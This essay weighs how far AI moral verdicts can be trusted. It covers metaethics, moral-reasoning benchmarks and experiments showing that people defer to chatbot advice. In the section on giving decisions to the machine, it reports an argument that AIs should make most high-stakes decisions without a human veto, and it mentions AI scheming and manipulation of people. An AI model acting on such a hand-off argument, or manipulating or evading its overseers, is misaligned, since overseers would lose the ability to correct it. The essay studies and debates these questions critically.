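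The remaining option is to wait and see what informed people think. The shrimp eater could check an LLM's verdicts against her own later views. On a larger scale, researchers could record the system's verdicts on a hundred disputed questions, then bring together people with different outlooks, give them the facts and several weeks to argue, and count how often they ended up agreeing with the system. The participants must not see the verdicts first, because their agreement might then show only that the system was persuasive.

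This would at least produce a percentage for contested questions, which none of the other methods does. The organisers would still have to choose the participants and decide what counted as informed. Some groups would remain divided, leaving nothing to compare the verdict with.

### What the verdict would be evidence of

The meaning of such a percentage would depend on what makes a moral claim true. This question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of morality.

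According to moral realists, some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, so slavery was wrong even when most people accepted it. On this view, the system's verdict of "wrong" is evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the system, the woman or any panel of informed people. Agreement with the panel matters only to the extent that reflection leads people towards the truth. Suppose the panel is right 80% of the time and the system agrees with it 90% of the time. The system is then right 70% of the time if the panel is right whenever they differ, and 90% of the time if the panel is wrong whenever they differ. The shrimp eater would end up at 50% in the first case and 79% in the second. Realism allows a machine to be right when every human is wrong, but it offers no direct way to tell whether this has happened.

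Other philosophers, such as Firth with his ideal observer, tie moral truth to what people would endorse if they were well informed and thought carefully. On this view, "Eating shrimp is wrong" means roughly that such people would condemn it, and the system's verdict is a forecast of their conclusion. The panel comes close to testing that forecast directly, although real participants still get tired and miss facts. If well-informed people would stay divided permanently, there may be no truth about shrimp to forecast. A good adviser should then be able to answer "neither", which the calculation for the shrimp eater did not include as an option.

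For a relativist, an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some culture or person. A verdict that doesn't specify whose standards it uses is incomplete, like "it is nine o'clock" without a time zone. If the woman lives in a fishing town where nobody objects to shrimp, an LLM's verdict might be accurate about the standards of Jains, who avoid harming animals, but give her no information about her neighbours' standards. She would learn more about those by asking her neighbours. If the relevant standards are her own, the verdict is evidence of what her values imply, and the system can be useful only if it has information about those values.

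LaCroix and Luccioni think that existing benchmarks assume moral realism without justifying it. They recommend talking about an AI system's values rather than its ethics, because people then have to say whose values they mean. This advice is useful even to a realist, because a developer who reports that a model is "90% ethical" has usually measured its agreement with somebody, and readers need to know with whom.

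### What the tests of 2026 measured

Lazar thinks current LLMs are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. His lab, which ran much of the research he relies on, doesn't score answers as right or wrong, because he thinks people in a liberal democracy can reasonably disagree about deep moral questions. An answer passes if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range.

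This standard is sensible for a product that millions of people with different values use, but "eating shrimp is wrong" and "eating shrimp is permissible" could both meet it. A model that picked one at random and then argued well for it could get full marks, and its verdict would deserve no weight.

The most detailed of these studies, Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), is about the considerations that models raise rather than their verdicts. Zhu and Lazar started from MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had asked models for a free-form analysis and scored it against those lists, and the best models scored only about 60–75%. Zhu and Lazar thought it was unfair to score the models' essays against the philosophers' checklists, so they asked the models for checklists too.

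On 100 dilemmas, the lists from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers listed. The same models' free-form answers scored between 68% and 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than MoReBench's instructions allowed. After LLMs rewrote those criteria more generally, the average score for free-form answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

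These figures call for caution, partly because an LLM did the scoring as well as the rewriting. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, captured 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so the checklist test seems poor at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. Nobody has measured how well humans do at the free-form task. The models also listed many points that the philosophers hadn't, but the largest group of these was about how to frame and think through a problem, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some may not count as moral considerations. Still, the study is decent evidence that an LLM can give the shrimp eater most of the considerations an ethicist would, though much weaker evidence that it weighs them correctly.

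Other results suggest that a model can have one of these abilities without the other. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added irrelevant material to moral cases and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features. The extra material affected the number of features they listed much more than the content. Yet Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted LLMs' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The experiments differed, so the comparison is rough, but a model could list the same considerations every time and still reach a different verdict.

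A further worry is that a model might give good answers by copying the form of moral reasoning, without any stable commitments behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up Haas and colleagues' distinction in *Nature* between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that LLMs can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives.

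Imitation alone is no reason to doubt that a machine's moral verdict is true, since a perfect imitation of a wise adviser would be right as often as the adviser. But nobody knows how the imitation will answer questions that the adviser never answered. Whether farmed shrimp have moral claims is closer to such a question than whether slavery is wrong.

### Good ratings

The shrimp eater would probably be most impressed by *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), in which Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a human ethicist and found that people rated the two similarly. These ratings measure perceived expertise. Readers can tell whether advice is clear, thoughtful and polite, but they can't easily tell whether it is correct, because if they already knew the answer they wouldn't need the advice.

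Some researchers hide the source of each answer, as Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) did in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* when they asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans. Hiding the source removes prejudice for or against machines, but not people's liking for long, fluent answers, which is partly why Lazar came to distrust human ratings in his own lab's work. It also doesn't correct moral errors that are common among the raters. Raters in a country where most people owned slaves or wished they did would have given a very high score to a chatbot that defended slavery politely.

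Ratings would carry more weight if readers were good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose readers approve of 80% of correct moral verdicts and 70% of mistaken ones. If the shrimp eater gave a verdict a 60% chance of being correct, learning that readers approved of it should raise that to about 63%.

None of this research measures how often a current LLM is right about contested moral questions, so she will have to guess. If she thinks there is one chance in four that the system is 90% reliable, and three in four that it is no better than a coin toss, she should expect it to be right 60% of the time. The verdict then raises her credence from 30% to 39%. That is enough to justify an evening's reading about shrimp, because she faces the question every time she orders dinner.

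## Machine moral conclusions that people cannot follow or will not accept

Suppose a future AI system reasons about ethics much better than any human, and the shrimp eater asks it about her dinner. It replies that shrimp farms are the smaller problem, because far more shrimp live in the sea and most of them die soon after hatching. It says people should spend a large share of their wealth on finding out how to help these wild shrimp.

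She may be unable to follow the system's argument, like the people who listened to the robots that protect sofas, or she may follow every step and still find the conclusion ridiculous. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects that most people wouldn't care much if a superintelligent AI told them that wild animal suffering was a big deal. Bentham's Bulldog is the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

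He gives two reasons to expect a very good moral reasoner to sound strange. First, nearly every past society did things that now look monstrous, such as torturing prisoners, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get nothing badly wrong. Second, people correct the moral mistakes they don't much mind correcting, so the ones that remain will tend to be those they want to keep.

A person can't take the strangeness of an AI's verdict about shrimp as a sign of wisdom. A system with a fault in its training would also reach strange conclusions, and far more of the possible conclusions about shrimp are wrong than right.

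### Whether machines could become that good

In the companion essay *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He doesn't say when. He argues mainly by comparison with humans. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and their philosophical ability was a by-product, yet they know things that nobody can check directly, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. Developers can aim for good philosophy deliberately, so he expects machines to become better at it than people. He also expects quick progress, because philosophy requires few physical experiments.

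A reader's comment on the Forethought essay disputes the example of the stars. People are confident that distant stars exist because, under a well-tested physical theory, nothing special happens at the edge of what we can see. The reader thinks moral knowledge also grows out of experience. If so, a machine can't produce much of it by thinking alone, however fast it thinks.

Another doubt is that an AI may reason well from a bad starting point. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, so a system that began by assuming that only mammals' pain matters could end up perfectly consistent and still wrong. A machine without feelings might also fail to see what is bad about pain. He replies that models trained on human writing pick up human intuitions, and that current models already describe pointless, intense pain as bad. This reply is weaker for shrimp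 than for people and dogs, because the people who wrote the training text mostly didn't think about shrimp.

### Choosing a moral reasoner by its record elsewhere

The essay's most promising proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, tries to get around the lack of checkable answers in ethics:

1. Train several superintelligent AIs on different *epistemic constitutions*, meaning different rules for forming beliefs. One might give great weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. One might trust judgements about particular cases and another general principles.
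2. Test them on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. Put moral questions to the systems whose constitutions did best, and trust their answers.

He would also consider pooling the views of several top performers, so that the quirks of any one constitution do less damage.

The obvious objection is that good reasoning may differ between physics and ethics. Physics may mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, but the right answer in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which a forecasting contest doesn't test.

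Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Say the winning system is right about 95% of checkable questions, and there is an even chance that its skill carries over to ethics. If the skill doesn't carry over, its moral verdicts are no better than coin tosses. Its expected reliability on yes-or-no moral questions is then

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

Even a perfect score on the checkable questions would raise this only to 0.75. Suppose the shrimp eater began with 1% confidence that people should spend a fortune on wild shrimp. By Bayes' theorem, as before, the system's verdict should raise her confidence to about 3%. If she were certain that the skill carried over, the verdict should raise it to about 16%.

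Bentham's Bulldog replies that the proposal gets us about as close to the right answers as we can get. He doubts that anyone could be assured of the answers if reasoners that excel everywhere else still can't be trusted. He adds that superintelligent systems might have better intuitions than ours because they would lack common human biases. For example, people neglect the scale of a problem when they can't picture it, and nobody can picture all the shrimp in the sea. The point about bias has some force. But even if no other method is better, that is no reason to think this one works, so it shouldn't raise the even chance in the calculation.

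The commenter who raised this objection on Forethought's page suggested adjusting for the differences between the domains. In reply, the author agreed that testers should also try the systems on questions whose answers can't be checked but about which people are already confident. This is sensible, but it makes strange conclusions less likely to survive, because the testers' own moral mistakes would count as right answers. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and his host, Fin Moorhouse, discuss a similar danger, that people who select against "weird" moral outputs could lock in something mediocre.

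The essay also describes a method in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever they conclude, and developers use the grades to improve them. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if the graders can recognise philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people usually can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. Moorhouse doubts that the method works as well as it needs to. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the ideal Kantian may be exactly as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case the method might produce excellent arguments for opposite answers about shrimp.

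### Conflicts that aren't mistakes

Queloz (2025), in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that moral truths may not fit together the way truths about geography do, which is a more specific reason to think that ethics differs from the checkable domains. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, so a model that has learned one of these facts can in principle work out the other, or detect an error when two claims conflict. If moral truths don't fit together like this, it will be harder for models to fill gaps and correct errors in what they learned about morality.

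He relies on *value pluralism*, the view that there are several basic values, that they can conflict by their nature, and that there is no common unit for weighing them against each other. Suppose the shrimp eater's mother is ill and has cooked shrimp for her. Kindness is a reason to eat them, and the animals' pain is a reason not to. According to a pluralist, both reasons are genuine, and she has cause to regret not acting on the other, whichever she chooses. But when two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, and she should trust both less until she finds out which.

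Scientists do well to treat a conflict between beliefs as a sign of error, so the tests in Shulman's proposal would favour constitutions that lead a system to do the same. If pluralists are right, such a system might discard a real value to make its moral views consistent, and so reach a conclusion that seems strange because it is wrong.

Utilitarians would reject Queloz's argument, since they think all values reduce to one, and so would Kantians who deny that duties ever truly conflict. Even a pluralist can find some order in ethics. For example, someone who thinks pain matters in crabs has reason to think it matters in shrimp. If moral truths don't fit together, humans will also struggle to extend them to new cases, so the argument doesn't show that people would judge better than machines.

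Queloz also concludes that even when an adviser tells a person what the moral considerations favour, she still has to decide for herself what to do. If she resolves always to obey the adviser, she must still decide when and how to act. His example is a choice between careers in philosophy and consulting. He thinks that when the considerations leave the choice open, it should be true to who the person is.

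This argument suits choices about careers better than choices about eating shrimp, because what matters most to the diner doesn't change what happens to the animals. Queloz gives her a good reason to keep making the decision herself, but a weaker reason to trust her own view of whether eating shrimp is wrong.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility that a superb reasoner could be doing the wrong kind of philosophy. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He describes philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care that a machine extends the practice their way, because that way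 is theirs. If so, teaching ethics to an AI is more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics.

He uses "human-like" to mean philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, so a conclusion can surprise everyone alive and still be human-like. The shrimp eater should ask whether people would come to care about wild shrimp if they thought about the question longer and better, or whether the system reached its conclusion through reasoning they would never endorse.

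Carlsmith expects that advanced AI systems will eventually be able to do human-like philosophy. He worries more about whether they would be disposed to do it, and in ethics nobody can check this by comparing predictions with events. Asking people may not help either. A very capable AI might know how to word a question to get a yes and how to word it to get a no, and people's answers would then reveal little about what they really think. Carlsmith believes that systematic manipulation of humans by AIs could be an existential catastrophe, and that our understanding of what counts as manipulation is quite underdeveloped.

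Wei Dai, who has written for years about AI and philosophy, objects in the comments that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree, so a machine that does philosophy as we do may share our mistakes. Developers would also have to impose one philosophical tradition on everyone, somehow reproduce them all, or find a compromise. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may differ over which philosophy they would endorse and compares this to the question of whose wishes an AI should follow, but he takes no strong stand on either issue.

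### Doubts about where values came from

If you learned that someone had given you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, you would no longer have good grounds for that belief, though it could still be true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use this example to introduce *evolutionary debunking arguments*, in which natural selection takes the place of the pill. According to these arguments, evolution shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were morally true.

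Evolution probably helps explain why people care more about babies and puppies than about shrimp. If so, the shrimp eater's feeling that the verdict is ridiculous is weaker evidence against it than it seems. But the same argument could also undermine her belief that pain matters at all, which the verdict depends on. A system trained on human writing may have got its concern about pain from people, so evolution may have influenced that concern too.

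Dale and Saad are mainly concerned about AIs that change their values in response to debunking arguments. A system might conclude, perhaps rightly, that favouring one's own species is a tribal bias. It might then give up the belief that friends and family are especially important, because that comes from tribal tendencies too. Dale and Saad think it would be hopeless to hide these arguments from a highly capable AI and dangerous to train it to accept all of them. They would rather have systems that revise their values too little than too much. Mishandling a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, though an AI that handles these arguments well may still be dangerous for other reasons.

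One proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In one proposed test, GPT-4 plays a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. All three receive fabricated evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how they evolved. They then vote on whether to kill a human in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The human is fictional, but the models are not told this. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no.

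The design assumes that doing nothing for a while is fairly safe. Dale and Saad admit that this assumption fails in combat and on motorways. It would also fail if the verdict about wild shrimp were correct, because a parliament that couldn't agree would leave the animals to suffer.

### Giving the decisions to the machine

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that even excellent moral advice would have much effect. He thinks people might not believe AI answers that differed from their explicit beliefs, just as they rarely take expert testimony seriously on non-empirical questions. Those who did believe the answers might still ignore them. He says that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He therefore argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves.

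He thinks they could be more virtuous and intelligent than humans, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He also thinks that following the wrong moral theory could waste almost everything good about the future. According to *totalism*, the best population is the one with the most total welfare. *Critical-level* theories count an extra happy life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. If maximising total welfare means creating vast numbers of barely happy people, then a totalist's ideal future could be worse than nothing on a critical-level theory. The critical-level ideal might contain only about 1% of the value that a totalist thinks possible.

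He doesn't propose to hand anything over to current models. The AIs would first have to meet six conditions:

- strong evidence that they aren't scheming
- a genuine interest in finding moral truths, and enough skill at philosophy to find some that people have missed
- willingness to change their values in response to new evidence
- stable preferences, which he thinks current AIs lack
- immense cognitive superiority, before they take over most decisions
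- a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company

He suggests testing philosophical skill by surveying professional philosophers on whether the AIs are better than the best humans. The survey would measure how expert the AIs seem to philosophers, who would face the same difficulty as the graders on the ladder.

He also opposes letting humans veto the AIs' decisions, which he compares to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is worth working through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, that its human overseers get 70% right, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

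(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

The overseers would therefore block almost four good decisions for each bad one they stopped. The veto would still be worth having if letting a bad decision through did more than four times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is plausible when people can make a blocked good decision later but can't undo a bad one. Carlsen's wins also prove that he is better than the beginner, while the 90% figure for the system would be somebody's estimate.

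Others would leave more control with humans. Queloz thinks people should stay involved in decisions because values conflict, and Dale and Saad would allow a human veto over some or all of the parliament's decisions. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and strengthen the institutions people already rely on. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well, and can do so without knowing the eventual outcome.

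Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that a hand-off to AIs would disenfranchise humans. He argues that most future beings with welfare will probably be conscious AIs, and that a society run by humans might give them no say. Giving them political rights could itself lead to the hand-off, because they would outnumber us. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because it leads to good decisions.

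Many people would reject some of these claims. They may think software can't be conscious, or that they have a right to a vote even if they use it badly. To see the hand-off as fair, they would have to accept moral conclusions they now find strange, and he has predicted that people often won't.

The other main worry is lock-in, which would make one set of values permanent. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that locking in today's best guesses about a good future risks locking in errors we can't yet see. Bentham's Bulldog agrees, but adds that leaving power with humans is risky too, because they have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. Still, copies of an AI could keep the same values indefinitely, whereas each generation of humans dies and leaves behind children who disagree with it. If humans hand over power early, he would like a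 legal process through which they could take it back. This would be a slow veto, and people would be most tempted to use it against the decisions they found strangest.

### Four responses to an unwelcome verdict

People who hear that they should spend a fortune on wild shrimp could respond in at least four ways:

| Response | If they can't follow the argument | What happens to their moral views |
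| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the verdict as a hypothesis | They have to look for reasons of their own | They change if the reasons convince people |
| Hedge | They can still act on the chance that it is true | They needn't change |
| Demand an argument humans can follow | They set the verdict aside | They change if the argument convinces people |
| Let the system decide | The decision goes ahead | They can stay exactly as they were |

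If people treat the verdict as a hypothesis, as Enoch suggests, biologists could study how young shrimp die and whether it hurts them, and philosophers could look for a reason pain would matter on a farm but not in the sea. But people then risk dropping a true claim because nothing they already believe supports it, or spending fifty years discussing it while the harm continues.

Someone who hedges gives the verdict some influence on what she does, even if she thinks it is probably false. Dale and Saad describe two rules she might use. Under *My Favourite Theory*, she acts on whichever moral theory she finds most credible, so at 3% confidence she would ignore the wild shrimp. Under *meta-decision theory*, she treats moral uncertainty like any other risk and multiplies probabilities by stakes. If a research programme uses up 1 unit of value and would be worth 1,000 if the verdict is true, its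 expected benefit is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, so she should support it.

Multiplying stakes by probability can let a claim with enormous stakes dominate even if it is very unlikely to be true. If the system next told her that bacteria matter, with stakes a million times greater, a one-in-a-million chance that it was right would outweigh the shrimp. It is also unclear how to compare stakes between moral theories that measure value differently. She could instead give each theory a limited share of her budget, according to how credible she finds it, so that some of the budget would go to the wild shrimp but not all of it.

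Demanding an argument for a machine's moral conclusion protects people from many faulty systems, but it rules out true conclusions whose shortest good argument is too long for a human to follow. It also rewards systems for being convincing, and Dai warns that human evaluations don't seem safe against superhuman optimisation. A system that has to persuade people may find a false argument that they like better than the true one. People could have a rival system attack the argument before they accept it, but they would then have to judge between two debaters cleverer than themselves.

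Letting the system decide is the only response that guarantees action on a verdict people neither understand nor believe. If the system is wrong, people may not notice, or may notice but no longer have the power to stop it. Even if it is right, it hasn't changed anyone's mind. It could close the shrimp farms and spend a tenth of the world's income on the sea, and the woman could still think both measures were absurd.

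## How people respond to a single piece of machine moral advice

Landes and colleagues studied whether AI moral advice changes what people think should be done and, if so, whether the change comes from the AI's reasons or from the mere fact that it recommended something. They gave people in the UK advice written by GPT-4o about a dilemma in which you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then find that you could get $300 for it online.

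One piece of advice favoured the higher price, on the grounds that the extra $100 could pay for education or new technology and that the uncle would understand. The opposite advice was that keeping the promise would build trust and bring more joy than the money. Both were four sentences long. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote all the advice in the three studies.

### The same words from a philosopher

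In the first study, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas, including whether to skip a birthday party for a concert by a favourite band. Each person saw either only self-interested advice or only altruistic advice. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants then moved a slider between the selfish option (−50) and the altruistic one (50).

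People who read the self-interested advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read the altruistic advice. It made no significant difference to their answers whether they thought a chatbot or a philosopher had written the advice. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot, but as more trustworthy only when the advice was altruistic. The self-interested advice influenced its readers even though they rated its quality at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

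This study compares two groups that received opposite advice. Participants answered only after reading the advice, and there was no control group without advice, so the 13-point difference between the groups could come mostly from one kind of advice or equally from both.

### An adviser that recommends potted plants

The second study, with 490 people, recorded answers before and after the advice. Participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. The researchers then asked them to help test an experimental system called AdviceAI and invited them to ask it two questions of their own. AdviceAI was really GPT-4o, instructed either to be very useful or only to look useful. When someone asked the version that was only meant to look useful about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties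 of potted plant.

Most people would stop consulting a colleague who gave answers like this, and the participants did notice. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the bad version's advice at −33 and the good version's at 38. AdviceAI then appeared to advise them on the original dilemma, using the text from the first study, and they judged it again. The estimates that Landes and colleagues report imply these average changes, where a plus sign means a more altruistic answer:

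| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After self-interested advice | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful | +6 | −18 | 24 |
| Useless | +11 | −18 | 29 |

The bad record didn't reduce the system's influence. If anything, the gap was wider, though the difference could easily be chance. Allowing for sampling error, a bad record might have narrowed the gap by about 5 points, but probably not by much more. This is good evidence that people largely ignored what they had learned about the system.

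The size of the gap is less informative. In the first study, AI-labelled advice had a clear effect on only three of the six dilemmas, and the researchers chose the laptop and car dilemmas from those three. Advice on a randomly chosen moral question would probably have less effect.

### Squirrels and sentient laptops

The third study tested the effect of the reasons given with the advice. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI and received self-interested advice in one of three forms. Some got the original advice with its reasons. Others got one sentence recommending the higher price, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make up the length. The rest got the advice with absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, or that fortune-telling squirrels predict fame for anyone who sells for more.

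The bare recommendation made answers about 7 points more selfish. The good reasons had no significantly greater effect than the recommendation alone. The absurd reasons made answers about 7 points more altruistic, moving people away from the AI's recommendation. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

They conclude that people defer to AI advice when it "seems good enough". On this reading, people check the answer for obvious faults and, if they find none, follow it because the AI recommended it. People often treat code from an LLM this way, running it as soon as it looks like it might work. This would explain why absurd answers to earlier questions did not reduce deference, while absurd reasons for the current answer did.

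The reading fits all three studies, but the third supports it less firmly than its headline result suggests. That study did not detect any added effect from good reasons, but it could have missed a fairly large one. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons shifted answers by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. A rough calculation from the same figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +7 points for the difference, so the reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect.

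The good reasons also gave participants little new information. Anyone who hears that a laptop would sell for $300 instead of $200 already knows the main reason to sell it for $300, and the restatement of the dilemma repeated both prices. A participant who read only the recommendation may have moved the slider because she thought again about what she could do with the extra $100. If so, she weighed a consideration she already had, and the AI contributed by prompting her to reconsider it.

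People may also answer differently the second time just because they have had longer to think. Everyone in the third study received advice, so we can't tell how much of the 7 points would have appeared without it. The second study gives weak evidence that the advice itself mattered, because opposite advice moved answers in opposite directions, which more time to think would not do alone. But the self-interested advice had the larger effect in that study, and part of that effect could be a general drift towards taking the money.

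Self-interested advice may also be a special case. Someone tempted by the extra $100 may want only permission, which "sell it for more" provides. If she were about to sell the laptop online and the AI told her to give up $100 for her uncle's sake, she might want to hear why. The third study didn't include altruistic advice without reasons, so this remains possible.

Even the reaction to the squirrels has two possible explanations. The absurdity of the argument may have stopped people from deferring to it. Or they may have reasoned that if this was the best anyone could say for breaking the promise, the case for breaking it must be weak. That would be a judgement about reasons, though a rather hasty one.

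### Trolleys and the wish to escape

Earlier experiments tested a choice with much higher stakes. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged one of two trolley cases. In the first, a person can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

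The advice influenced judgements of both cases, whether or not participants knew it came from a chatbot. In the bridge case, it reversed the majority view. Yet 80% of participants claimed they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

Many of the participants who said they would have judged the same without advice may have been right, since advice they already agreed with would not have changed their view. But they can't all have been right. The advice was assigned at random, so the groups should have held about the same views beforehand, yet the judgements people said they would have made on their own differed according to the advice they had read. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that the others would have judged the same without advice.

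The size of the effect is uncertain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who disagreed with the advice may have been more likely to forget or misreport it, and excluding those who did would overstate the advice's effect.

The same three researchers then tested whether ChatGPT's arguments explained its influence. They ran this experiment in May 2023 with 1,269 people and published it in 2026 as *Justification optional*. They reused two of the old ChatGPT answers on the bridge case, and for some participants they deleted everything except the recommendation. Their preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gives the percentage of each group who thought it right to push the stranger:

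| Named adviser | Told to push, with argument | Told to push, no argument | Told not to push, with argument | Told not to push, no argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A moral adviser | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |

The answers of people ChatGPT told to push and people it told not to differed by 43 percentage points when the advice included arguments and by 54 when it didn't. The difference between these figures isn't statistically reliable, but the results leave little room for a large benefit from the arguments, so they are stronger evidence than the laptop study that reasons added little. The arguments were not very good, however. In their first paper, the researchers described them as well phrased but not particularly deep, and the question already contains the best-known argument for pushing, that five lives are more than one.

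*Justification optional* suggests that advice might offer people an easy escape from a dilemma. Both options in the bridge case are terrible, and someone who must pick one may be glad of any recommendation. The findings of Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, are consistent with this. In two studies with 1,925 people, those with a stronger "personal fear of invalidity", roughly a dread of getting decisions wrong, were more open to influence from both ChatGPT and experts. Trust in AI did not predict who was influenced.

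The wish to escape explains the laptop results less well. Selling a laptop is not very agonising. In the second and third studies, people had also already answered before AdviceAI did, so they had nothing left to escape from unless their first answer still bothered them.

Krügel and colleagues also propose that people follow the advice first and find it plausible afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the adviser's moral authority lower than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, but they rated the identically worded advice as more plausible. The researchers infer that people exaggerated the advice's plausibility to make up for the chatbot's lack of authority.

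A simpler explanation is that people need more convincing to follow a chatbot, so those who do follow one are those who found its advice especially plausible. The preprint's other figures support this. When ChatGPT's advice came with an argument, participants who followed it rated it about half a point more plausible on a scale from 0 to 6, but the difference among all participants was only about 0.2.

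### When explanations did make a difference

An experiment from Russia suggests the opposite. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. The 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas, most of them variations on the trolley problem. A control group answered alone. Another group answered after hearing scripted answers from several other people. Two more groups heard answers from an AI. One of these got only the answers, and the other also got a sentence or two of moral philosophy, such as an appeal to minimising harm. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against common moral opinion.

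An assistant played recordings in a synthetic, robotic voice and no AI took part, so the results concern how people act when they believe a machine is speaking.

Venerina and colleagues report that the AI that explained its answers influenced people about as much as the human group did, and much more than the AI that didn't. Their interviews suggest that the difference came from how people saw the AI. Several people who heard only answers dismissed it as a soulless machine or as one whose makers hadn't finished training it, and one of them said he or she was "unquestionably superior to AI". People who heard explanations more often credited the AI with knowledge of ethics.

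The three tests of adding reasons differ in almost every respect:

| | Laptop or car | Bridge | Russian experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 663, online | 1,269, online | 165, about 40 in each group |
| Advice | One written recommendation | One written chatbot answer | 18 spoken answers |
| Source of the words | GPT-4o, August 2024 | ChatGPT, December 2022 | Scripted recordings |
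| Measure | Change on a 100-point slider | Share who approved of pushing | Average distance from "predicted" answers |
| Effect of adding reasons | None detected | None detected | Large |

Repetition may account for much of the conflict. People can accept one odd recommendation as good enough, but a machine that gives a dozen in a row without explanation begins to look broken, which is how the interviewees described it. A brief reference to an ethical principle could make the same answers look deliberate. If so, the Russian result would fit the account of Landes and colleagues quite well, because the explanations would have removed a warning sign. Participants in Russia also answered aloud straight after the machine while a researcher listened, whereas the online participants could answer in private.

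Another possibility is that the Russian result is wrong. Groups of about 40 often produce exaggerated differences, and Venerina and colleagues describe their measure inconsistently. They calculated how far each person's ratings were from a set of "predicted" answers, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity. In one passage they write that these predicted answers came from the control group, which had heard no advice. If so, a small distance means that people kept to ordinary opinion, and the explained advice had the *least* influence. They also describe the scripted answers as deontological (putting moral rules above outcomes), but later discuss a shift towards utilitarian decisions. The interviews support the abstract's interpretation, but until someone clarifies the measure or repeats the experiment, the result can't outweigh two much larger studies.

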